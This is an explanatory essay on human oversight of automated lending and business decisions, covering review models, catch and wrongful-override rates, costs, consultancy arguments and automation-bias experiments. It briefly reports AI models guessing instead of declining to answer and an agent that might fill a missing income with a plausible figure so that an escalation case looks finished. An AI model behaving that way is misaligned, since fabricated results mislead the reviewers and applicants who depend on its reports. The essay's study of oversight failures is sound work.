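# Human oversight of automated business decisions: the case for a strategic role, and whether reviewers catch machine errors

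## Ways of overseeing automated decisions, and how to tell whether errors are caught

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people monitor the decisions software makes and correct the bad ones. Companies let software decide whom to interview, which loans to grant, how much stock to order and which changes to make to their own computer systems. Sometimes a statistical model produces a score and a fixed rule turns it into a yes or a no. Sometimes an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting through other software, does the whole job. Many consultants and managers argue that people should stop checking such decisions one at a time and should instead oversee the systems as a whole. How good that advice is depends largely on how many of the machine's errors people notice when they do check, and how many good decisions they change for the worse, both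 of which a company can measure.

Lending is a convenient example because loan decisions are numerous and similar. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an online decision to award a loan as one of two examples of automated decision-making in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*. The American lending marketplace Upstart (2026) originated 558,014 loans in the second quarter of 2026 and classed 91% of its loans as fully automated. For a personal loan, this means that nobody at the company had to be involved between the customer's first request for a rate and the final funding. For car and home-equity loans, it covers only the steps up to approval, because some places require a person to act before the money is paid out. The examples that follow use a smaller, invented lender whose system approves or refuses 10,000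 applications a month.

### What the person sees, and what the person can change

In case review, usually called "human in the loop", a person checks a single machine decision before or shortly after it takes effect. At the lender, a reviewer opens one application, sees the applicant's income, credit history and the system's proposed answer, and confirms or reverses that answer. The reviewer has power over that application alone, so if the system misjudges every self-employed applicant, the reviewer can only correct the errors one at a time as the files arrive. At five minutes each, 10,000 reviews a month take about 830 hours, or a little over five full-time jobs.

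Monitoring, or "human on the loop", means that a person watches a system that acts on its own and steps in when something looks wrong. The lender's monitor watches running figures on a screen, such as approvals per hour or the share of applications with missing data, and does not normally open individual files. An alarm goes off when a figure leaves its usual range. If the approval rate jumps from 60% to 85% one morning, the monitor can pause the system before most of the money has gone out, but finding out why the rate jumped is a separate job.

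Under strategic oversight ("human above the loop"), people set a system's goals, limits and permissions and judge its overall results, but don't decide individual cases. The lender's credit committee might accept a default rate of up to 4%, require the system to escalate any loan above $20,000 to a person, and meet every quarter to review losses and complaints. The committee can change the rules or shut the system down, but it never sees an applicant's file.

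The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* use similar names, listing human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary, describes human-in-command as general control over the whole system, including the choice of whether to use it, but not necessarily monitoring of particular processes. Strategic oversight is similar but puts more weight on the goals and limits that people set in advance.

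A company can combine several kinds of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers that pass information to each other. In the real-time layer, people can stop or change individual outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report. In the systemic layer, developers review results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same mistake can report it to someone able to fix its cause. Under the same framework, any overseer needs the right information, the ability to notice and interpret it, the authority to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. For example, a loan reviewer who sees the score but not the payslip lacks the information needed, however attentive they are.

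The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Oversight is meaningful when the person takes an active part that improves decisions, rather than performing a formality. It is effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The definitions overlap, but effectiveness is easier to test, provided that one can say what counts as an error.

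### What counts as an error

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use "error" to cover both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Finer categories help a business because evidence of different kinds of error appears in different places and at different times.

Factual errors are the easiest to catch. For example, the software might read a monthly income of $4,200 as $2,400 and refuse the loan. A reviewer with the payslip can see this in a minute, without having to predict whether the applicant would repay.

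Wrong predictions are harder to detect, because a loan with an estimated default risk of 5% can default without anyone having made a mistake. Reviewers can only judge such estimates by comparing them with outcomes across many loans. Out of 1,000 borrowers with that estimate, roughly 50 should default, and if 120 do, the estimates were too low. The outcomes may take a year or more to appear, and there are none for refused applicants because they have no loan to repay.

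An unfair rule also tends to be hard to detect from a single case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a hiring system selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which would signal unfairness under the standard set by the system's provider. The overseer or a supervisor often has discretion over whether to treat it as actual unfairness. With ten candidates of each sex, the gap amounts to one person. At the lender, with 5,000 women and 5,000 men applying, the same gap would be 500 people, yet each refusal could still look normal on its own. The EDPS describes a similar problem at the British exams regulator Ofqual in 2020. Ofqual's algorithm standardised grades using each school's past performance, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, with disadvantaged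 students affected most. Someone checking one grade against the rule could have found that the algorithm had applied the rule correctly.

Harmful actions matter more as companies hand work to AI agents. An agent told to clear out duplicate applications might delete 300 live ones. Anyone could recognise the error, but perhaps only after the records were gone, so a check "shortly after" helps much less than it does with a refusal letter.

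The goal itself can also be badly chosen. Suppose the lender tells its system to maximise income from interest and fees, and the system comes to favour people who will struggle for years and keep paying late charges. Its facts are right and its predictions are excellent, so a reviewer who compares each decision with the goal will find nothing to correct.

A reviewer's catch rate, meaning the share of the machine's wrong decisions that the reviewer notices and corrects, cannot reach 100% if some errors leave no trace in what the reviewer can see. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of mistakes in American food-assistance payments, includes the same limit for an AI that flags errors to people. Raising the AI's detection of visible errors to 100% did not improve its detection of the types it could not see. If a fifth of the lender's errors are invisible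 in the file, a reviewer who corrects three quarters of the visible ones has an overall catch rate of 60%.

### Ability and readiness to object

A review can end in four ways: the reviewer corrects a machine error, lets it through, confirms a correct decision, or reverses a correct decision, which is a wrongful override. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can fail to detect inaccurate outputs and that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies. Public discussion of oversight is mostly about missed errors.

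Langer, Baum and Schlicker analyse these outcomes with signal detection theory, a psychological theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory assumes that each file leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, and that the reviewer objects when suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average than right ones, but some right decisions look strange and some wrong ones look fine. Sensitivity is how far apart right and wrong decisions are in the suspicion they raise, and so how well the reviewer can distinguish them. Response bias is where the reviewer sets the threshold, and so how readily they object given the same evidence.

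A manager who tells reviewers to be more critical may only lower their threshold for overriding a decision, so they catch more errors but also reverse more good decisions. Showing them the payslip helps them tell errors from good decisions, which can raise the catch rate without increasing wrongful overrides. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants, could appear as either a raised threshold (the reviewer sees the problem but defers to the machine) or a loss of sensitivity (the reviewer no longer looks).

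Langer and colleagues point out that before the same analysis can be applied to unfairness, someone has to choose a standard of fairness. Without one, there is no fact about which objections were correct, so there is no catch rate to calculate.

### The net effect of review

Three numbers determine whether review reduces errors. The error rate e is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong before anyone reviews them. The catch rate is h, and the wrongful override rate f is the share of the machine's right decisions that the reviewer reverses. Of all decisions, a share e starts out wrong, and the reviewer leaves e(1 − h) of that in place. A share 1 − e starts out right, and the reviewer spoils (1 − e)f. Adding the two gives

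final error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate would be e. Review lowers it only if corrections, e·h, outnumber wrongful overrides, (1 − e)·f.

Suppose the lender's system gets 5% of its 10,000 monthly decisions wrong, or 500, and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. They correct 300 and miss 200. If they also reverse 4% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 380 errors, so the lender pays for 10,000 reviews and ends the month with 580 wrong decisions instead of 500. If f, the share of correct decisions that reviewers reverse, is 2%, they add 190 errors and the total falls to 390. Review breaks even when f is 300 divided by 9,500, or about 3.2%.

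That margin is narrow because the machine makes nineteen right decisions for every wrong one, so even a low rate of wrongful overrides can add many errors. The margin narrows further as the machine improves. If reviewers still catch 60% of errors, then for review to reduce total errors, the wrongful override rate must stay below 15% when the system is wrong 20% of the time, and below 0.6% when it is wrong 1% of the time.

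A reviewer can catch many errors without making decisions significantly more accurate. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one language model answered questions, a reviewer model accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model revised the rejected ones. When the model reviewed its own answers, it detected more errors than any other reviewer in the study, but accuracy did not rise significantly because it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain, with 2.3 rejections per useful repair compared with 6.6 for self-review. Self-review did little damage only because the answering model repeated its correct answer after 15 of 18 false rejections. If it had switched to a wrong answer each time, accuracy would have fallen below the level with no review.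 The reviewers were not human, so these rates can't be applied to a loan office, but a loan office can count false rejections and useful repairs alongside errors caught. The study also suggests why a company might want a second opinion before an override takes effect.

Signal detection theory adds to the formula a link between h and f, which do not move independently. If suspicion follows a bell curve of equal width for right and wrong decisions, the two curves lie about two standard deviations apart for the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly reverses 4% of correct decisions. The figures below show the results for the lender's 10,000 decisions when this distance, the reviewer's sensitivity, stays fixed and only the threshold for reversing a decision changes.

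| Wrongful override rate | Catch rate | Machine errors left | New errors | Total errors | Cost if a machine error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 500 | 0 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 76.5% | 118 | 950 | 1,068 | 2,130 |
| 4% | 60% | 200 | 380 | 580 | 2,380 |
| 2% | 48% | 260 | 190 | 450 | 2,790 |
| 0.7% | 32.5% | 337 | 67 | 404 | 3,440 |

If all errors count equally, the lowest total this reviewer can reach is about 400, which requires missing two-thirds of the machine's errors. Anyone who judged reviewers by catch rate alone would prefer the one who more than doubles the lender's errors.

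### Where the simple formula misleads

The result changes when errors differ in cost, as they nearly always do in lending. Suppose every machine error is an approval that will end in default, every wrongful override turns away someone who would have repaid, and a default costs the lender ten times as much as a lost customer. The last column of the table shows that any of these reviewers is then better than none, and the most suspicious one is now the cheapest. In general, review lowers the total cost of errors when e·h times the cost of a machine error exceeds (1 − e)·f times the cost of a wrongful override. In the case where review raised the number of errors from 500 to 580, it lowers the total cost once a machine error costs about 1.3 times as much as a wrongful override.

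These are the lender's costs, and the 950 creditworthy people whom the most suspicious reviewer turns away each month would probably weigh them differently. Wrongly overriding a refusal costs the lender more than wrongly overriding an approval, because it leads to defaults, so a lender would do well to count the two kinds of override separately. Staff time is also a cost. In the good case, where review cuts errors from 500 to 390, removing those 110 errors takes 10,000 reviews. At five minutes a review, that is more than seven and a half hours of work per error removed.

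The formula also works only when there are two possible answers, so that reversing a wrong one always gives the right one. When the system sets an interest rate or a loan amount, a reviewer can notice a mistake and replace it with another. The SNAP simulation treats detecting and correcting as separate steps, each with an 80% chance of success in its main version, so only 64% of detectable errors are fixed. When AI flags and ordinary review were combined, changing only the human success rate in correcting flagged errors from 60% to 100% raised the number of jurisdictions reaching the target from 24 to 27. In that combined set-up, a failed correction did more harm than a missed flag, because cases the AI had flagged got no ordinary review afterwards.

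The catch rate also depends on the software being reviewed. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (2026) examines people who check whether two faces matched by software belong to the same person. Stricter security settings reduced the number of false matches, but those that remained were harder for people to detect. Reviewers' own rate of false positives also varied nearly twofold across four commercial algorithms, and it varied significantly even between algorithms of comparable accuracy. A company therefore can't assume that h measured on its old system will hold for a new one.

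The effect could be large. Suppose the lender buys a better model that is wrong in 2% of cases instead of 5%, but the remaining errors are subtle enough to halve the catch rate to 30%. Reviewers still reverse 2% of right decisions. In 10,000 decisions, they reduced the old model's 500 errors to 390. The new model makes 200 errors, of which reviewers miss 140, and they add 196 of their own, for a total of 336. That is fewer than before, but more than the 200 the lender would have without review.

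### What an approval rate hides

Few companies know their catch rate. Most can easily find out how often reviewers agree with the machine, but an agreement rate of 98% isn't enough to conclude that the system works or that reviewers are inattentive. In each of the following three versions of the lender, reviewers reverse exactly 200 of 10,000 decisions.

| | Machine errors | Errors corrected | Right decisions reversed | Wrong decisions left |
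|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, alert reviewers | 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 |
| Poor model, inattentive reviewers | 1,500 | 180 | 20 | 1,340 |
| Good model, reviewers who object at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 392 |

The approval rate is 98% in every row, but the number of wrong decisions left after review varies more than thirtyfold. Reviewers who object at random nearly double the errors of a good model, yet a dashboard would show the same approval rate for them as for alert reviewers.

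An average can also hide very different treatment of different people. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager whose software marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review every score, but looks first at the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person is involved. A single agreement rate for the manager would combine the considered decisions with the rubber-stamped ones, and agreement would, if anything, be lowest among the candidates the manager reviewed carefully.

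To tell the three lenders apart, someone needs correct answers from a source other than the machine and the reviewer. Repayment records help, but only for approved loans and only after a long delay. The lender could instead ask experienced underwriters to decide a random sample afresh, without seeing either earlier answer. At an error rate of 5%, a sample of 400 decisions would contain about 20 machine errors. If reviewers had caught 12 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly lie between 36% and 81%. This uncertainty is one reason to use seeded errors, which are known mistakes that a company places among real cases. The company can plant enough of them to estimate the catch rate as precisely as it needs.

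## The argument for moving people from operations to strategy

Most of the advice to stop checking individual decisions comes from consulting firms and software companies. One of the fullest versions is McKinsey's *The agentic organization*, published in 2025. It describes a company in which AI agents run whole processes, such as signing up a customer or closing the books, while people work mostly "above the loop" and enter it only where human contact matters. People keep final accountability, but compliance officers write policies, watch for outliers and adjust how closely people are involved instead of doing "line-by-line reviews".

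McKinsey reports from its own client work that two to five people can already supervise 50 to 100 agents, or 10 to 50 agents each. A supervisor who did nothing else in an eight-hour day would have about 10 to 48 minutes per agent. If each agent completed 100 tasks a day, that would be 6 to 29 seconds per task. Nobody can review a loan file in that time, so the staffing ratio only works if people don't review most individual decisions.

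Microsoft, which sells AI agents, presents the change as a gain for employees. In *Agents, human agency, and the opportunity for every organization* (2026), its latest annual Work Trend Index report, Microsoft says people get more room to "direct the work, make the calls, and own the outcomes" as agents do more of the execution. It also warns that approving one bad output is manageable but that the risk compounds when many get through. It therefore wants companies to decide who reviews the agents' performance and who may change their workflows.

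The professional services firm Deloitte is more guarded. It suggests that leaders decide in advance what agents may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what agents must escalate. It also suggests that companies slow some processes so that people have time to step in. It wants staff to keep enough knowledge of operations to spot when agents are wrong, and warns against leaving people as "the default catch-all for approvals and blame".

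The argument is more ambitious when applied to banks. BCG's *How retail banks can put agentic AI to work* recommends moving staff from routine checks to exceptions, judgement and customers, and cites the firm's own estimate that agents could cut banks' costs by 30% to 40% by 2030. Saptarshi Ganguly, interviewed in McKinsey's *Banking and AI*, expects people to be in the loop at first and their involvement to decrease significantly over time. On that view, case review is a temporary stage while a bank learns to trust the system.

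All of these firms sell the change they recommend, as advice or software. They may still be right, but they offer little evidence on the points that matter most. McKinsey gives a staffing ratio but doesn't report how many errors those two to five people caught or missed. Microsoft surveyed 20,000 workers, but it excluded anyone who never uses AI and relied on the workers' own accounts of what AI had done for them.

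The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do. This is a forecast about jobs, not a recommendation to stop checking outputs.

"Above the loop" also covers more than one arrangement. In the McKinsey podcast episode *AI is everywhere. The agentic organization isn’t—yet*, senior partner Alexis Krivkovich illustrates the phrase with the American Arbitration Association, which handles disputes outside the courts. McKinsey helped redesign the association's process so that agents build the timeline, go through the facts and both sides' arguments, and reach a summary decision. A person then considers whether they agree, which is still case review. The compliance officer who writes policies and watches outliers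 has a different job, so good results in arbitration wouldn't show that a company can stop looking at single decisions.

### Five premises

Put together, the proponents' case comes to something like this:

1. Machines make many routine decisions as well as staff do, and more cheaply.
2. Checking every decision costs too much and catches too little.
3. People keep an advantage in setting goals, weighing trade-offs and handling exceptions.
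4. From a strategic position, people can notice and correct what goes wrong.
5. People in that position can answer for the outcome.

The advice could still be bad even if the first three claims are all true, because people may not be able to see from above what is going wrong. A company that followed the advice would then have removed a check without replacing it. Experiments on reviewers can test whether case review catches too little. Whether people can correct a system from above and fairly answer for it depends on what they can learn from limits and overall results, and on how much actual power the responsible person has. Evidence from 2026 already bears on the other claims, which concern how good and how cheap the machines are, what review costs, and whether people are still better at strategy.

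### How well machines do routine work, and at what price

"Routine decisions" can mean two things. One is a narrow question that a system answers hundreds of thousands of times, as with Upstart's automated loans, where repayments eventually show how well the system did. The premise is strongest for decisions like these. The consultants, however, mostly mean agents that run a whole process, reading documents, passing work to each other and acting in other software. The evidence on that kind of work is more mixed.

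*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a trial in which the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, with staff grading the results by hand. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch's research is harder than the work on most loan files, so the result doesn't refute the premise for clerical tasks. It also suggests that two models with similar benchmark scores could give a company very different work.

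AI also falls short on tests closer to routine office work. On AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9% and Fable 5.2 followed with 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But AI agents are improving quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* covers a test in which human evaluators compare an agent's work on 240 freelance projects with a paid professional's. The share on which the best agent did at least as well rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, so any verdict on this premise could be out of date within a year.

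Average accuracy also doesn't show how consistent a system is. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5% and about 91%. The upper limit applies if all the questions were equally hard, since 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.625. Unlike a fixed scoring formula, which gives the same applicant the same answer every time, an agent might refuse someone it would have approved the day before.

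Small error rates add up when agents work in a chain. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) gives the example of opening a bank account, which takes five to seven agents. If six agents each made errors 2% of the time, independently, and no later step corrected them, about 11% of new accounts would contain at least one error.

Oversight depends a good deal on whether a system signals when it lacks an answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports how often models guess in a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% instead of declining to answer, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55%. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was only 4% in the firm's October tests, so a buyer can avoid heavy guessing by choosing a different product. These rates won't carry over directly to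 a loan office, where an agent with the payslip in front of it has less need to guess than a model recalling facts from memory. But if an agent fills in a missing income with a plausible number, a case it should have escalated will look finished.

Better models may also make errors that are harder to see. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test based on weeks-long projects with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. The best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would find only by combining several sources. A reviewer with five minutes per file is unlikely to do that.

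McKinsey estimates that agents can cut the full cost of opening a bank account by 80%, from about $50 to $150 per customer to about $10 to $30. The estimate is an illustration based on standard benchmarks, not a particular bank's accounts. However, McKinsey Quarterly's *Is that AI agent worth it?* cites a survey in which 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. MarketScale's *60% of agentic AI costs go to response refinement* (2026) reports that one in five of the 1,719 participants in McKinsey's 2026 State of AI survey said their organisations had limited their use of AI because of its running costs.

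The same McKinsey survey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. This is weak evidence against the premise, because a company can save on routine work without earning more. It may have spent the savings on the next project, or competition may have forced it to pass them on to customers. McKinsey's *Agentic AI will shake up banking, shrinking global profit pools* reports early uses in which agents cut manual workloads by 30% to 50%, but forecasts smaller profits for banks as a group.

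The premise is therefore believable for narrow decisions that a system makes in large numbers and whose results are later known. For agents that run whole processes, it holds only in some cases, and a company can find out which only by measuring the error rate on its own work.

### What it costs to check every decision

According to McKinsey, human oversight can account for 70% to 75% of the variable costs of running a bank's AI customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, account for only 20% to 25%. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites these figures in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. McKinsey presents them as a frequent pattern but doesn't name the banks behind them.

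Oversight's share of variable costs, about 72%, means less than it might seem to because it leaves out the computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. The share can also rise while those variable costs fall. If token prices halved and the reviewers worked exactly as before, it would rise to about 81%.

The 70% to 75% figure also does not seem to describe a bank that checks everything. For opening accounts, McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10% to 20% of the agents' runs. If the figure reflects a similar rate, and if all of that money went on case review, reviewing every run would raise variable costs to between four and eight times their present level, which supports the premise. But McKinsey's estimate of $10 to $30 per new account already includes two to four teams of people providing oversight, so a bank could review a minority of cases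 and still make very large savings.

At an assumed $40 an hour including overheads, the invented lender's 830 hours of review a month cost about $33,000, or $3.33 per decision. Suppose, as before, that every machine error ends in a default and costs ten times as much as a wrongful override, and that reviewers reverse 2% of correct decisions. The table shows how much a single machine error must cost before full review pays for itself.

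| Catch rate | Machine wrong in 5% of cases | Machine wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $119 | $829 |
| 30% | $254 | $3,268 |
| 10% | $1,075 | never |

In the top left case, reviewers correct 300 machine errors and make 190 of their own, which count as 19 because each costs a tenth as much. Review therefore saves the lender the cost of 281 machine errors, which covers the wage bill if each error costs $119. A lender that loses $5,000 on a typical default would gain from full review in every case except the last. For a retailer that loses $5 when its software orders one carton of shampoo too many, review at $3.33 an order would save money only if reviewers corrected mistakes in more than two-thirds of orders.

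The claim that human review costs too much is true for numerous decisions with little money at stake, but doubtful for expensive ones. For loans, even with the less accurate machine, the result differs by a factor of nine depending on whether reviewers catch 60% or 10% of its errors. We therefore can't settle whether review costs too much until we know how well reviewers catch errors, which depends on how automation bias and complacency affect them.

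Human review also causes delay, which reviewers' wages don't reflect. McKinsey worries that too much oversight will slow agents to human speed, and a customer who waits two days for an answer may borrow elsewhere. Deloitte sees some value in delay, because errors can otherwise multiply before anyone notices. A slow check makes sense before a lender pays out a loan, but it may not be worth having when an agent updates an internal record that anyone can change back.

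Few proponents argue for ending human review of individual cases. The Business Times piece argues that the level of oversight should depend on risk. A suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient might go to a person, while an agent that assembles documents with tightly limited permissions might not need a reviewer. Pan notes that guidelines from Singapore's financial regulator also call for controls in proportion to risk.

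At the lender, escalating 15% of applications would mean 1,500 reviews a month, which would take about 125 hours and cost $5,000. If those files contained 300 of the machine's 500 errors, one in five of the escalated decisions would be wrong. Reviewers who caught 60% of those errors could wrongly reverse up to 15% of the correct decisions before they increased the total number of errors, compared with about 3% if they reviewed every application. But the other 200 errors would go unreviewed. And if the system were no better than chance at choosing which files to escalate, those files would contain only 75 errors and most of the advantage would be lost. Selective review is cheap, but it depends on the system, or a rule someone has written for it, picking out the files likely to contain errors, and a model that guesses when it lacks a basis for an answer does this poorly.

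### Whether people are still better at strategy

The claim that people still have an advantage in strategic judgement seemed more plausible in 2025 than it does now. Much of strategy depends on forecasts, such as how many more borrowers will default if the lender relaxes its rules, and forecasts are easier to score than most other judgements.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. Their lead had been 1.25 points in spring 2026 and about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The summer gap is far too small to show which team is better (p = 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time).

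Individual professionals did somewhat better than the team result suggests. Four of the ten outscored every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Most bots were much weaker than the best ones, and Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. A company therefore can't assume that the forecasting agent it buys will match a good human.

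Other results from 2026 support this argument. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company says he now thinks hard-to-quantify judgement matters less than he used to believe. He argues that people often rely on it because a thorough analysis would take them too long, while an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He also cautions that tournaments are closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests, and that AI agents are sometimes overconfident or misapply probability.

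Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The Metaculus comparison doesn't contradict this prediction, since the bots have matched people but not outperformed them. But a tie still counts against the premise that people are better.

However, tournament questions, unlike a company's own, concern public events and have a definite answer within months. Whether the lender should enter a new market depends on private information and on what the lender does afterwards, and it may never be clear whether the decision was right. Machines' parity with people at forecasting removes one reason to think people are better at strategy, but the other reasons remain largely untested.

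A 2025 experiment complicates the argument because it tested executives using AI rather than AI alone. In a *Harvard Business Review* article, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders report asking more than 300 managers and executives to predict the share price of the chip maker Nvidia a month ahead. Half then discussed their forecasts with colleagues and half consulted ChatGPT, before everyone revised their answers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and they made worse forecasts than those who had talked to colleagues.

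The forecasts covered one stock over one month, so a good month for Nvidia could have proved the optimists right. The chatbot was also far weaker than current forecasting agents. The growth in confidence is more worrying because it doesn't depend on how the price turned out. Senior people who oversee a system will get much of their information from AI summaries, and seniority evidently doesn't protect them from trusting those summaries too much.

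There is better evidence for a human advantage in deciding what matters. In Epoch's trial, Hong found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a reason to be cautious about McKinsey's proposal that "critic agents" should check other agents. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but found it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. That is one writer's impression of one model, but working out what is wanted is part of the work that the premise assigns to people.

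The boundary between operations and strategy is moving, however. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a test in which a user told Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales staff which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The business may not make money, but the person set a target and a limit and the model chose the strategy, which is much more than the consultants' division of labour leaves to machines.

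### Choosing goals as a matter of authority

A defender of the third premise can reply that people should set the goals whether or not they are better at it than machines. Suppose the lender's credit committee considers raising the default rate it will accept from 4% to 6%, so that the system approves 7,000 applicants a month instead of 6,000. Defaults among each month's borrowers would rise from 240 to 420, so 820 more people would get loans they repay and 180 more would default. A machine might forecast those numbers better than anyone on the committee, but whether 820 repaid loans are worth 180 defaults depends on how much weight the owners' losses and the borrowers' hardship deserve. The company's directors gave the committee the authority to take risks with the owners' money, and better forecasts don't transfer that authority to anyone else.

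This seems right, and it makes the premise much less vulnerable to new results from forecasting tournaments. But if people belong at the top because of their authority, it doesn't follow that they will do the job well. A committee that understands its options only through the machine's forecasts may have little real control over the decision.

The argument from the committee's authority doesn't cover exceptions either. When the system escalates an applicant whose income comes from three countries, the reviewer mostly has to judge whether that person will repay, and the committee's authority doesn't help with that. The reviewer has to be more accurate than the system on the files that are hardest for the system, and a company would have to measure how often that happens.

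## Automation bias and complacency

Reviewers miss some errors because the file doesn't show them, and others because they don't know enough to recognise them. They also miss errors they would have caught if no machine had been involved. Psychologists attribute these misses to automation bias and complacency. If both effects are strong, the proponents of strategic oversight are largely right that checking every decision catches too few errors.

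Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. Complacency means checking a system less because it has seemed reliable. Suppose the lender's system misreads an income of $4,200 as $2,400 and recommends refusal. A reviewer who sees $4,200 on the payslip but refuses the applicant anyway, assuming the system must be right, shows automation bias. A reviewer who misses the error because they stopped opening payslips after months without a misreading shows complacency. The applicant is refused in both cases, but an instruction to open every payslip would only help with the complacent reviewer.

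Anchoring is more general than automation bias, because any starting figure pulls a later estimate toward it, whoever supplied the figure. Suppose the system proposes a credit limit of $10,000, and a reviewer who would have chosen $6,000 settles on $9,000. A colleague's proposal might have had the same effect. To show that the machine matters, a researcher has to compare its advice with identical advice from a person.

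A missed error does not by itself prove automation bias, because people who rely sensibly on a good tool will also sometimes follow wrong advice. If a system is right 95% of the time and the reviewer has only a vague doubt, accepting its decision is the better choice, even though this will occasionally let an error through.

Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a reviewer approves a loan on a forged payslip that the fraud check passed. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as with the misread income. These categories describe the error rather than its cause, and a complacent reviewer who never opens the payslip will make both kinds.

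### The flight simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight trials, each lasting just over eight minutes.

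Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
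|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the other figures from the total. On the six unannounced events, any response counted as noticing.)

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

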